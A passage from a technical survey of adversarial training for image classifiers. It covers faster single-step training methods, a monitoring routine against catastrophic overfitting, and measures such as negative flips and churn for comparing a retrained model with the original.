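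*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a penalty that needs less computation. It applies to abnormal adversarial examples, which are altered images whose loss is lower after the attack than before. A few appear before the collapse, when the network is still mostly robust. Penalizing them adds hardly any computation to training.

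These remedies may not carry over to other losses. *BulletTrain* (Hua, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports that combining single-step training with the TRADES loss gave a clean accuracy of 93.94% but a robust accuracy of 4.48%, and that adding GradAlign did not help.

### Attacking fewer images

Kaufmann and colleagues sped up random-start FGSM training by discarding part of the training set in the third epoch. On CIFAR-10, discarding a random 20% of the images reduced training time by 15% and AutoAttack accuracy from 44.59% to 39.63%. Discarding 60% reduced training time by 47% and accuracy to 33.54%. Choosing the images by their loss was worse than choosing at random, and removing those that the network already classified confidently was worst.

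Shortening training is a much better way to save the same amount of time. When Wong and colleagues trained the same type of network on all the images, halving the epochs from 30 to 15 lowered robust accuracy by only about one point. They tested against PGD instead of AutoAttack, but that cannot explain a ten-point difference. Data pruning seemed to work better on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, where accuracy stayed at 70% with 60% of the images removed, but results there varied by more than seven points between runs.

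Hua and colleagues keep all the images and vary the number of attack steps. They distinguish images that the network gets wrong even without an attack, images that it gets right but an attack can make it misclassify (boundary examples), and images that it gets right even under attack. In a test on MNIST, ordinary 7-step PGD training gave a robust accuracy of 90.6%. Without attacks on the boundary examples, robust accuracy stayed below 40%. Skipping attacks on the images that were already wrong did not lower robust accuracy, and skipping them on the images that withstood attack lowered it by 1.4 points.

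The difficulty is finding the boundary examples without attacking everything first. BulletTrain, their method, estimates them from the network's output on the clean images:

1. Run the clean batch through the network. Images with a wrong answer get no attack steps.
2. Rank the other images by the variance of their class probabilities, which is low when the network is undecided between classes.
3. Estimate how many images can withstand an attack from the robust accuracy on recent batches, reduced by a fifth as a precaution.
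4. Give that many of the most confident images two attack steps, and the remaining correct ones ten.

In a CIFAR-10 run with TRADES, 28% of images got ten attack steps, 54% got two and 18% got none. The average was 3.9 steps instead of ten, so each update took 4.9 sequential passes instead of 11. The predicted speed-up was 2.3 times and the measured one was 2.2 times, from a baseline of 45 hours. Clean accuracy rose from 84.92% to 85.89%. Under 100-step PGD with ten restarts, robust accuracy was 54.32%, compared with 54.33% for full TRADES. There was also almost no difference under a 1,000-step attack.

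Giving every image the same small number of steps works less well than varying the number by image. Hua and colleagues trained with two steps for all images, which was three times as fast as full TRADES but lowered robust accuracy under 20-step PGD from 56.61% to 50.56%. BulletTrain, with three steps for boundary examples and two for the confident images, was equally fast and reached 55.93%.

### Attacking in fewer epochs

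Gupta, Dube and Verma (2020), in *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs*, found that attacks early in training contribute little to the final network's robustness. They trained a network with PGD, then tested the finished network on adversarial examples computed with its weights from earlier in training. It classified those from the early epochs about as well as unaltered images. The weights change so much during training that attacks on the early ones are mostly irrelevant to the final network.

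They therefore train on unaltered images until the loss levels off, specifically until an epoch's loss is within a set percentage of the average over the preceding epochs, and use 10-step PGD from then on. If a share $a$ of the epochs includes the attack, and such an epoch costs $R$ times as much as an ordinary one, the cost relative to full adversarial training is

$$a+\frac{1-a}{R}$$

For a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, full adversarial training took 14.7 hours and ordinary training took 2.2, so the ratio $R$ was 6.7. The delayed method took 7.8 hours, which implies that it ran attacks in about 45% of the epochs. It reached 87.9% clean accuracy, compared with 86.8% for full PGD training, and 47.4% robust accuracy under 100-step PGD, compared with 46.5%.

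Stopping both methods soon after the first cut in the learning rate increased the advantage of delayed training. It then took 4.1 hours instead of 10.9, and its robust accuracy under the same attack was 51.2% instead of 47.4%. The improvement from less training is a sign of robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images slowly declines late in training. This is a different problem from catastrophic overfitting. With a smaller network, ResNet-50, delayed training saved slightly more time, but its robust accuracy was about one percentage point lower than that of full PGD training with early stopping. On a schedule roughly half as long, it saved only 28% of the training time.

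The delay saves less when the attack already takes little compute. With single-step training, where $R$ is about 1.7, attacking in 45% of the epochs would save about 22%.

Fine-tuning a finished network is the extreme case of delayed adversarial training, since all the ordinary epochs are already complete. Jeddi and colleagues needed only ten epochs of adversarial fine-tuning, a twentieth of a 200-epoch run with the same attack. But their figures for PGD training from scratch are the same as those Shafahi and colleagues give for their 5,418-minute run, which is a slow baseline. With the faster schedule of Wong and colleagues, PGD training from scratch came within about a percentage point of the fine-tuned network's robust accuracy in 40 epochs, so the real saving in epochs may be closer to a factor of four than twenty.

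Gupta and colleagues advise against starting from a fully trained network. In their experiments, both clean and robust accuracy were lower if they switched to attacked images after the learning rate had dropped. But they left the learning rate low after the switch, so the weights could not change much. Their result is a reason to raise the learning rate again before fine-tuning, and it does not contradict the success of Jeddi and colleagues. Besides saving compute, fine-tuning may have the advantage of keeping the network closer to the original.

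### Which savings hold up under AutoAttack

Most of the early papers tested with PGD and used different networks and schedules. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, retrained more than twenty methods on equal terms, using a small network (ResNet-18), 100 epochs, no additional data and three runs each. The CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 include the following:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Minutes |
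|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step PGD with weight averaging | 82.4% | 50.5% | 117 |
| Multi-step PGD without it | 85.4% | 44.3% | 116 |
| FGSM from the unaltered image | 69.2% | 37.3% | 33 |
| FGSM from a random start | 77.7% | 43.1% | 32 |
| Free training | 75.2% | 44.3% | 33 |
| N-FGSM | 78.6% | 47.8% | 32 |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 79.4% | 48.0% | 94 |
| GAT | 85.1% | 49.2% | 48 |
| LIET | 80.7% | 50.0% | 43 |
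| NuAT | 81.0% | 50.1% | 49 |

GAT, LIET and NuAT are newer single-step methods. GAT and NuAT add penalties to the training loss, and NuAT's penalty keeps the model's outputs on clean and attacked images similar. LIET withholds label information during training. Plain FGSM still has some robustness in the table because Pan and Yao kept the best copy of the model from each run, and the FGSM copy came from before the collapse.

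Pan and Yao write that good single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training, but on CIFAR-10 this is true only when PGD training is done without weight averaging, which all the fast methods use. Compared with PGD training with averaging, LIET and NuAT are about half a point less robust and 2.4 to 2.7 times as fast, and this saving is well supported. Free training and random-start FGSM are about 3.6 times as fast but six to seven points less robust. N-FGSM takes no longer than random-start FGSM and is almost five points more robust. GradAlign saves only a fifth of the time, so there is little reason to use it on this task.

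The same experiments show how a PGD test can favour a faster method. LIET reaches 56.0% under 50-step PGD and averaged PGD training reaches 54.2%, but averaged PGD training scores higher under AutoAttack. The claims for BulletTrain, delayed training and ten-epoch fine-tuning rest on PGD tests, and their differences from full training are often smaller than this gap of about two points. These methods do save time, but it is less certain that they match full training's robustness.

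Results can also change with the dataset. GAT is only 1.3 points behind averaged PGD training on CIFAR-10, but almost five points behind on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, where its AutoAttack accuracy is 22.1%.

Pan's later method resets the weights to their running average whenever accuracy on held-out images attacked with PGD falls too far. With about half the computation of averaged PGD training, it reaches practically the same AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 (50.45%) and is 0.25 points better on CIFAR-100 (27.15%). Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the resets, but none of the four runs with resets did. The comparison figures come from Pan's own benchmark, so an independent repetition would be useful. The resets also depend on the penalties in Pan's training loss, and they do not prevent collapse in plain FGSM training, where the running average eventually drifts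 too.

All these networks are small and have an AutoAttack accuracy of about 50%. The most robust CIFAR-10 networks exceed 70%, and were trained on hundreds of millions of synthetic images with ten attack steps. It is still unknown whether a single step would be enough at that scale.

### Monitoring a run

The training loss does not reveal a collapse, so a cheap run needs its own test with a stronger attack. A suitable routine for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is:

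1. Before training, set aside 1,000 labelled images and never train on them.
2. After every epoch, measure three accuracies on these images: clean, under the training attack, and under 10-step PGD with steps of 2/255 and a random start. The PGD test adds about 8% to the computation of single-step training.
3. Save the weights whenever PGD accuracy reaches a new high.
4. Stop if PGD accuracy falls more than 10 points below its best value, and go back to the saved weights. With 1,000 images the standard error is about 1.6 points, so chance alone will rarely cause such a drop, while a collapse far exceeds it.
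5. If PGD accuracy declines slowly over many epochs, the cause is probably robust overfitting. End the run and keep the best saved copy.
6. Test the final network once with AutoAttack on separate test images, using 32-bit arithmetic.

The number of attack steps in the second item matters. Wong and colleagues used five steps on a single batch of training images and found that this was enough. But Pan found that accuracy under 3-step PGD rose to 86% during a collapse, while 10-step PGD showed that the model was losing its robustness. The clearest sign of catastrophic overfitting is that accuracy rises under the training attack while it falls under 10-step PGD.

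A test after every epoch will detect a collapse but usually cannot predict one. Pan found a warning sign only by checking every 50 batches. The cosine between the directions of the training attack and PGD fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before the collapse, less than one epoch.

Returning to the saved weights gives a usable model, but a less accurate one than a full run would have produced. When Wong and colleagues stopped plain FGSM training just before its collapse, clean accuracy was 71.14% and robust accuracy 38.86%, compared with 83.81% and 46.06% for a full run with a random start. Restarting with a smaller step or a more stable method such as N-FGSM is usually better. Using averaged weights instead requires first recomputing the network's normalization statistics (the stored means and variances of its internal values) for those weights. Pan reports that the averaged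 network's advantage disappears without this step.

One successful run is weak evidence that a method is reliable, because some methods collapse only on some runs. In the benchmark, the AutoAttack accuracy of a method called ELLE averaged 32.5% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 25 points. A team that plans to retrain regularly should therefore run each method from several random starts before choosing one, and include the failed runs when calculating how much time the method saves.

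## Measuring how the retrained model differs from the original

Even a retrained model with good robust accuracy will mostly receive unaltered inputs, and it will answer some of them differently from the original. Researchers usually report the change in clean accuracy, which can leave out most of these differences. For example, in *Understanding Deep Learning defenses Against Adversarial Examples Through Visualizations*, Echeberria-Barrio, Gil-Lerchundi and colleagues (2024) used stored adversarial examples to retrain the last layers of a network that detects breast cancer in tissue images. Accuracy fell from 85.1% to 84.3%, and they rated the effect on predictions as very low. But these accuracies are consistent with the retrained network making new mistakes on anywhere from 0.8% to 15.7% of the images.

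### Flips and the change in accuracy

To find the new mistakes, run both models on the same $n$ labelled test images and compare the answers image by image. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, define the negative flip rate as the share of images that are negative flips. With $\hat y^O$ for the original's answer, $\hat y^R$ for the retrained model's answer and $y$ for the correct label,

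$$\mathrm{NF}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf 1\big[\hat y^O_i=y_i,\ \hat y^R_i\neq y_i\big],\qquad \mathrm{PF}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf 1\big[\hat y^O_i\neq y_i,\ \hat y^R_i= y_i\big]$$

where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. PF is the positive flip rate, the share of images on which retraining corrected a mistake.

The change in accuracy follows from these two rates. For each image, let $o_i$ be 1 if the original is right and 0 if it is wrong, and define $r_i$ in the same way for the retrained model. The difference $r_i-o_i$ is 1 for a positive flip, −1 for a negative flip and 0 for every other image. Averaging over all images gives

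$$\mathrm{Acc}_R-\mathrm{Acc}_O=\mathrm{PF}-\mathrm{NF}$$

PF cannot be less than zero, so NF is at least as large as the loss of accuracy. NF also cannot exceed the retrained model's error rate, because every negative flip is one of that model's errors. In the cancer example, these limits are 0.8% and 15.7%. The true figure is probably closer to 0.8%, because most of the network did not change, but Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues do not report the number of flips.

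In a hypothetical test of 10,000 images, the original model gets 9,500 right and the retrained model gets 8,700 right, including 8,550 that the original also gets right.

| | Retrained model right | Retrained model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original right | 8,550 | 950 | 9,500 |
| Original wrong | 150 | 350 | 500 |
| Total | 8,700 | 1,300 | 10,000 |

Accuracy falls by 8.0 points, but someone who relied on the original model would see new mistakes on 9.5% of the images. These negative flips exceed the fall in accuracy because the retrained model also corrects 1.5% of the images.

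Flip rates apply to any task with right and wrong answers, but they require correct labels and treat all mistakes as equally serious. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) notes their use for new versions of language models and for models trained on human preferences. In these cases, refusing to answer a harmless question can count as a negative flip.

### Churn

Churn is the share of inputs on which the two models give different answers, whether right or wrong:

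$$\mathrm{Churn}(O,R)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf 1\big[\hat y^O_i\neq\hat y^R_i\big]$$

Churn includes all flips, plus the images on which the two models give different wrong answers. In the constructed case, flips make up 11.0% of the images. Both models are wrong on another 350 images (3.5%), and the table does not show whether they give the same wrong answer. Churn is therefore between 11.0% and 14.5%. With two classes, each image has only one possible wrong answer, so churn would be exactly 11.0%.

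*On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues, 2021) proves that churn is at most the sum of the two models' error rates, which is 18% here. This limit helps when only the two accuracies are known.

Churn needs no labels, so a team can measure it on the inputs its system receives every day. But a corrected mistake counts the same as a new one.

### How much two ordinary trainings disagree

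Adversarial training accounts only for churn beyond the level found between two ordinary networks with different random seeds, a control that comparisons often lack.

Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained ten networks on each of several datasets and measured the churn between them. They also report churn separately for the images a network got right and those it got wrong, which on CIFAR-10 is 2.62% and 53.82% respectively. A negative flip is a different answer to an image that the first network got right. The first network got 93.97% of images right, so the negative flip rate is 2.62% of 93.97%, or 2.5%. The last two columns of the table come from this calculation. Positive flips are equally common, since the networks have the same accuracy on average.

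| Dataset | Accuracy | Churn | Negative flips | Both wrong, with different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.0% | 5.7% | 2.5% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.3% | 26.8% | 8.4% | 10.0% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 15.2% | 4.5% | 6.3% |

Yan and colleagues found similar levels on ImageNet. Two networks, both with 78.3% accuracy, differed on 10.4% of the images, from which they estimate about 5.2% negative flips. Another pair, with error rates of about 30%, had 6.4% negative flips.

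If the constructed case were a CIFAR-10 network, about 2.5 of the 9.5 points of negative flips would probably occur even without adversarial training. Subtracting the control churn of 5.7% leaves between 5.3 and 8.8 points. This is approximate because a less accurate network may also vary more from seed to seed. Retraining a second model with a different seed measures that variation. If several ordinary networks get an image right and several retrained ones get it wrong, adversarial training is the likely cause. If the retrained networks disagree about the image, the random seed is at least partly responsible.

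The control should match the way the team made the retrained model. In a test with a smaller CIFAR-10 network, Bhojanapalli and colleagues found 7.96% churn between runs that differed in every random factor, and 5.74% between runs with the same initial weights. A model fine-tuned from the original shares much more with it than initial weights, so churn between two independently trained models would be too high a baseline. A better control is the original model given the same amount of extra training on unaltered images. Repeating a run with the same seed can also leave differences. With the same initial weights and the same data in the same order, churn was zero on CPUs but still 3.7% on GPUs, because GPU computations are not exactly repeatable.

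Changing the training data also changes a model's answers. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, trained small networks on random resamples of nine chemistry datasets. Two networks trained on different resamples differed in accuracy by 1.3 to 4.2 points on average, but they disagreed on 8.0% to 21.8% of the test items. The training sets had fewer than 5,000 items, so these figures are probably too high for large image datasets. If the retrained model used additional data, the control still needs the same data.

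The procedure also suits image classifiers. It involves training ten networks and comparing all 45 pairs on one fixed test set, then resampling the pairs to calculate confidence intervals. Each network appears in nine pairs, so the pairs are not independent and the intervals are probably too narrow. Resampling the ten networks instead would avoid this problem.

### Allowing for different error rates

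A model with more errors has more opportunities for negative flips. To allow for this, Yan and colleagues divide the negative flip rate by the rate expected if the two models' errors were unrelated:

$$\mathrm{NF}_{\mathrm{rel}}=\frac{\mathrm{NF}}{\mathrm{Acc}_O\,(1-\mathrm{Acc}_R)}$$

In the constructed case, this ratio is 9.5% divided by 12.35%, or 77%. For two ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, it is 43%, based on figures from Bhojanapalli and colleagues.

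Error consistency is a related measure, which *Beyond accuracy* (2020) used to compare image classifiers with people. *LAION-C* (2025) gives the formula as

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance from their accuracies. A value of 1 means that they fail on exactly the same images, and 0 means that their errors overlap only as much as chance predicts. In the constructed case, $p_o$ is 0.890 and $p_e$ is 0.833, so $\kappa$ is 0.34. For two ordinary CIFAR-10 networks it is about 0.57.

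Neither measure completely removes the effect of accuracy. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) shows that the possible range of $\kappa$ depends on the gap between the two models' accuracies. With accuracies of 95% and 87%, even a retrained model that repeats every mistake of the original cannot have a $\kappa$ above 0.52 or a relative flip rate below 65%. A comparison with the control therefore exaggerates how different the errors are, so it is safer to also report the raw flip rates and their possible limits.

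### A significance test for the constructed case

McNemar's test checks whether a difference in accuracy could be due to the choice of test images. It uses only the flips, because the other images do not affect the difference. If the two models were equally accurate on all images of this kind, a flip would be equally likely to go either way. With $b$ negative and $c$ positive flips, the test statistic is

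$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}=\frac{(950-150)^2}{950+150}\approx 582$$

Chance alone would produce a test statistic above 3.84 only 5% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the loss is 8.0 ± 0.6 points, which is far from zero, so the loss is very unlikely to be an accident of sampling. The exact binomial version of the test is more reliable when there are no more than a few dozen flips.

The test compares the number of flips in each direction, not the total. With 1,000 flips each way, the statistic would be zero even though a fifth of the answers had changed from right to wrong or the reverse. The result also applies only to these two trained networks. Retraining with different seeds might not lose as much accuracy, and only more runs can show whether it would.

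### Changes within classes

For each class $k$, the change in accuracy is

$$\Delta_k=\mathrm{Acc}_R(k)-\mathrm{Acc}_O(k)$$

where both accuracies include only images whose correct label is $k$. With ten equally large classes, a total loss of 8 points could mean 8 points in every class, or 40 points in two classes and none in the others.

This measure does not show which labels the lost images received instead, which requires a table of correct labels against answers for each model. It is also noisy for small classes. If flips were as common in each class as in the constructed case overall, the standard error of $\Delta_k$ would be about 1.0 point with 1,000 images per class, as in the CIFAR-10 test set, and about 4.6 points with 50 per class, as in the ImageNet validation set. A loss of 8 points in one ImageNet class could therefore easily be chance. With a thousand classes, some will look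 much worse by chance alone, so the worst ones are worth testing again on new images.

### Changes in the probabilities

A model's probabilities can change a lot without changing its answer. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, measure this with the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JSD}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\left[\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,m_i)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q_i\,\|\,m_i)\right],\qquad m_i=\tfrac12(p_i+q_i)$$

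Here $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the two models' class probabilities for image $i$. The divergence is zero if the probabilities are identical and at most the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.69).

Suppose there are two classes, and the original model gives the correct one a probability of 95% but the retrained model gives it 55%. The answer stays the same, but the divergence is 0.119. If the probability instead falls from 51% to 49%, the answer changes but the divergence is only 0.0002. The divergence also does not show whether the new probabilities are better. It is most useful when other software uses the probabilities, for example to send uncertain cases to a person.

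Calibration error measures whether a model is right as often as its confidence suggests. The usual version sorts the images into groups $B_j$ by the probability of the chosen answer and compares average confidence with accuracy in each group:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_j\frac{|B_j|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_j)-\mathrm{conf}(B_j)\big|$$

A group of predictions with an average confidence of 90% and an accuracy of 80% has a calibration error of 10 points. Ordinary networks are often poorly calibrated too. In a study by Bhojanapalli and colleagues, they had errors of 4.0 points on CIFAR-10, 15.2 on CIFAR-100 and 3.7 on ImageNet. The retrained model's error should therefore be compared with the original's rather than with zero.

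A model with a low calibration error is not necessarily useful. For example, a model that guesses among ten equally common classes with 10% confidence is perfectly calibrated. The measured error also depends on how predictions are grouped. Two models with the same error may be overconfident on different images.

### Similarity of internal representations

Two networks can also be compared by the values in their inner layers. A common measure is linear centered kernel alignment, or CKA. Put the values for $n$ images into a matrix with one row per image and one column per neuron, and subtract the mean from each column. For matrices $A$ and $B$ from the two networks,

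$$\mathrm{CKA}(A,B)=\frac{\|B^\top A\|_F^2}{\|A^\top A\|_F\;\|B^\top B\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result is between 0 and 1. It does not change if the neurons are in a different order or if all values are multiplied by the same number.

Two networks can have similar internal representations and still give different answers. Klabunde and colleagues compared ImageNet networks trained with increasingly large perturbation budgets. As robustness increased, the representations just before the final layer became more similar, but the networks agreed less on ordinary images. Similarity as measured by CKA was slightly higher on images where the networks disagreed than on those where they agreed. Training a new final layer on the existing representations raised agreement, so much of the disagreement seems to come from the original final layer.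 The networks in each pair had different architectures, so their agreement rates cannot replace a comparison between networks that differ only in random seed. The similarity trend did not clearly hold on CIFAR-10.

CKA is more informative for examining how retraining worked. *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (2023) uses it to compare a network's representations of clean and attacked images. The representations differ considerably in ordinary networks but are similar in adversarially trained ones. Such a comparison may help explain a change in behaviour, but it is not a reason to release a model or hold it back.

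### Robustness negative flips

A new model can also lose robustness on particular images. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, define the robustness negative flip rate as

$$\mathrm{RNF}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbf 1\big[\hat y^O(x_i')=y_i,\ \hat y^R(x_i'')\neq y_i\big]$$

where $x_i'$ is the result of an attack on the original and $x_i''$ the result of a separate attack on the retrained model. An image counts if the original withstood the attack on it and the retrained model did not.

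This rate cannot exceed the original model's robust accuracy, so if the original is an ordinary network with no robustness, the rate is zero even if the retrained model fails under every attack. The measure becomes useful when one robust model replaces another. Angioni and colleagues compared models with robust accuracies between about 56% and 63%, and found such flips even when the new model was more robust on average.

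At a much smaller budget, an ordinary original model would have some robustness to lose, but how much would depend heavily on its random seed. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on MNIST that differed only in their seeds. The networks' accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.057 points. Le and Cao then tested 100 images per network with a program that tries to prove that no alteration within the budget changes the network's answer. At a budget of 0.007, the program succeeded for 54.3% of the images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points between networks. Part of this spread comes from the choice of budget, since the average falls from 82% at 0.006 to 22% at 0.008. Even so, flips between two such networks would mostly reflect their seeds.

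Weak attacks also distort the rate. If an attack fails to find an existing adversarial example for the original model, the image counts as withstood and may produce a false flip. If an attack fails to find one for the retrained model, a real flip goes uncounted.

### A procedure for judging a retrained model

There seems to be no accepted standard for how much change is tolerable, so a team has to set its own limits, preferably before it sees any results. It needs the original model, the retrained model and a control. The control is a second model trained in the ordinary way or, if the retrained model was fine-tuned, the original fine-tuned on unaltered images. A second retrained model with a different seed is also valuable. The data should include labelled test images that were not used for training or for choosing the saved weights, labelled cases where mistakes would have serious consequences,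 and recent unlabelled inputs from actual use.

1. **Robustness.** Run AutoAttack on the retrained model with the test images and the intended budget. Stop if robust accuracy misses the target, because there is then no benefit to justify the other changes.
2. **Accuracy and flips.** Run both models on the unaltered test images, fill in the four-way table and calculate the confidence interval for the loss. Stop if the unfavourable end of the interval exceeds the limit. In the constructed case that end is 8.6 points, so the model would fail a limit of 8 points despite an apparent loss of exactly 8.
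3. **Control.** Measure flips and churn between the original and the control on the same images, and subtract them from the retrained model's figures. Stop if the remaining negative flips exceed the limit.
4. **Classes and costly cases.** Calculate the change for each class and list the negative flips among the costly cases. Stop if a class loses more than the limit and the loss recurs on new images or in the second retrained model. Among costly cases, a single flip that recurs in both retrained models may be enough reason to stop.
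5. **Probabilities.** If other software uses them, compare the calibration errors of the original and the retrained model. Hold the release until someone has corrected the probabilities or reset the software's thresholds. Dividing all the class scores by one suitable constant often corrects overconfidence without changing any answers, so this problem rarely requires another training run.
6. **Inputs from actual use.** Measure churn on the unlabelled inputs, for both the retrained model and the control. If the retrained model's churn is much higher than on the test images, the test set probably does not represent actual use. Label a random sample of these inputs and repeat steps 2 to 4 on it before releasing the model.
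7. **Robustness negative flips.** Measure these only if the original was already robust, using the same strong attack on both models. Stop if they exceed the limit on cases where an attack would do serious harm, even if average robust accuracy has improved.

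## Loss of clean accuracy and whether it can be avoided

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255, early robust networks scored about ten percentage points below ordinary ones. A much larger robust network from 2024 has caught up with those ordinary networks, but it used far more training images and computation. Researchers disagree about whether better training could remove the loss entirely.

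### How large the loss is

The best measurements compare two networks with the same design and data, one trained normally and one adversarially. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained such pairs at several budgets in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) added SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which groups part of ImageNet into a few broad classes such as dog, bird and insect. In the table, pixel values run from 0 to 1 and robust accuracy is accuracy under PGD.

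| Dataset | Budget | Clean accuracy, ordinary | Clean accuracy, robust | Change in points | Robust accuracy | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.3% | 99.4% | +0.1 | 95.1% | Tsipras and colleagues |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.3% | 97.4% | −1.9 | 89.9% | Tsipras and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 92.2% | 89.6% | −2.6 | 69.9% | Tsipras and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 92.2% | 86.5% | −5.7 | 57.8% | Tsipras and colleagues |
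| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 92.2% | 79.6% | −12.6 | 41.9% | Tsipras and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.8% | 83.5% | −10.3 | 43.5% | Yang and colleagues |
| SVHN | 8/255 | 95.9% | 91.7% | −4.2 | 54.2% | Yang and colleagues |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 (1.3/255) | 93.5% | 90.3% | −3.1 | 82.3% | Yang and colleagues |

On CIFAR-10, each doubling of the budget roughly doubled the loss. The loss also depended on the task, and at the same budget it was less than half as large for house numbers as for CIFAR-10 photographs. Restricted ImageNet, where the loss was small, combined a very small budget with broad classes. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes and a budget of 4/255, the free-training network of Wong and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 60.4%, while the ordinary networks of Bhojanapalli and colleagues averaged 76.0%. These networks are not a matched pair, so the difference of almost 16 points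 is only a rough estimate of the loss from adversarial training.

Adversarial training against very small alterations can leave clean accuracy almost unchanged. Tsipras and colleagues also trained networks against attacks with a limit on the overall length of the alteration (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes). With a limit of 20/255, the CIFAR-10 network lost 0.4 points of clean accuracy, and its robust accuracy was 84.7%, compared with 45.6% for the ordinary network. With a limit of 320/255, the loss of clean accuracy was 16.5 points.

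Leaving unaltered images out of training explains only part of the loss of clean accuracy. In CIFAR-10 training with a perturbation budget of 8/255, Tsipras and colleagues left half of each batch unaltered. This reduced the loss of clean accuracy from 12.6 to 7.5 points, but it also lowered robust accuracy by 4.4 points.

Bartoldson and colleagues' best network has a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%. Its clean accuracy is within 0.2 points of the ordinary CIFAR-10 network in the table, but an ordinary network of the same size, trained on the same 300 million synthetic images, would probably do better. Bartoldson and colleagues put the best clean accuracy from ordinary training at about 100%, so the loss could still be as large as six points.

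A similar comparison is even harder to make fairly for the most robust ImageNet networks. The ViT-g network of Wang and colleagues, for example, would have to be compared with an ordinarily trained version that saw the same billions of web images at the same reduced size.

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) divides a network's error under attack into clean error, from images it gets wrong even when they are unaltered, and boundary error, from images it gets wrong only when they are attacked. The best network of Bartoldson and colleagues has 26.3% error under attack, made up of 6.3% clean error and 20.0% boundary error. Almost a quarter of its failures under attack are therefore on images it gets wrong even without an attack, and correcting those could improve both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack.

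### When clean accuracy rises

The MNIST gain in the first row of the table is 0.05 points (0.1 after rounding), or five of the 10,000 test images, and could easily be chance. Tsipras and colleagues found clearer gains when they trained on only a small part of each dataset. In that case, adversarial training works as data augmentation, which adds altered copies of training images with the same labels. The network learns from the copies that small changes do not matter, which it could not learn from so few originals. The gain was largest on MNIST and smaller on CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet. As the training set grew, the gain shrank and eventually became a loss.

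Dankworth and colleagues found in their traffic-sign experiments that retraining with PGD raised clean F1 scores even with the full dataset. They also made a biased version of the dataset by adding a small coloured rectangle in the same place on every picture, with a different colour for each class. A network could therefore learn to classify the pictures by the colour and ignore the sign.

| Network | Traffic signs, before | After | Biased version, before | After |
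|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0.968 | 0.973 | 0.522 | 0.965 |
| M3 | 0.985 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| ResNet-8 | 0.831 | 0.907 | 0.296 | 0.861 |
| Vision transformer | 0.917 | 0.932 | 0.132 | 0.926 |
| VGG-16 | 0.880 | 0.990 | 0.689 | 0.988 |

The low scores in the biased column suggest that four of the networks had learned to rely on the rectangle and that it did not help them on the test pictures. The attack's random start alone can shift each colour value by up to 0.3 of the pixel range. This makes the rectangle an unreliable clue during retraining, which probably explains part of the recovery.

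The gains on the unbiased signs probably have more to do with the original networks. ResNet-8 averaged a score of 0.831 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.114, so some runs evidently scored well below what the network could achieve, and any further training might have helped. The attack may also have been milder than a budget of 0.3 suggests. Dankworth and colleagues kept a software library's default settings for everything except the budget. If the defaults were ten steps of 2/255, a common choice, the attack could move each pixel value by only 0.08 from its random starting point, and most of the change to the image would have been random noise.

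Their experiment with program code had the opposite result. They fine-tuned a small language model to recognize functions with security flaws, then trained it further on functions altered in ways that do not affect what the code does, such as renaming. Its F1 score fell from 0.569 to 0.423. In the image experiments, half of the retraining data was clean, but here they used only altered functions that had changed the model's answer. This could explain the different result, although the scores after retraining varied widely between runs (standard deviation 0.167). With a version of the attack aimed at the model's reasoning about memory safety, the score rose to 0.587, but this gain is smaller than the variation between runs of the original model.

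Adversarial training is most likely to raise clean accuracy if the original network had too little data, stopped training too early or relied on a misleading clue. A well-trained network with a large dataset has none of these faults to correct.

### A model in which the loss is unavoidable

Tsipras and colleagues proved that for one simple artificial task, no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. Each example belongs to class $y=+1$ or $y=-1$ with equal probability, and has $d+1$ features:

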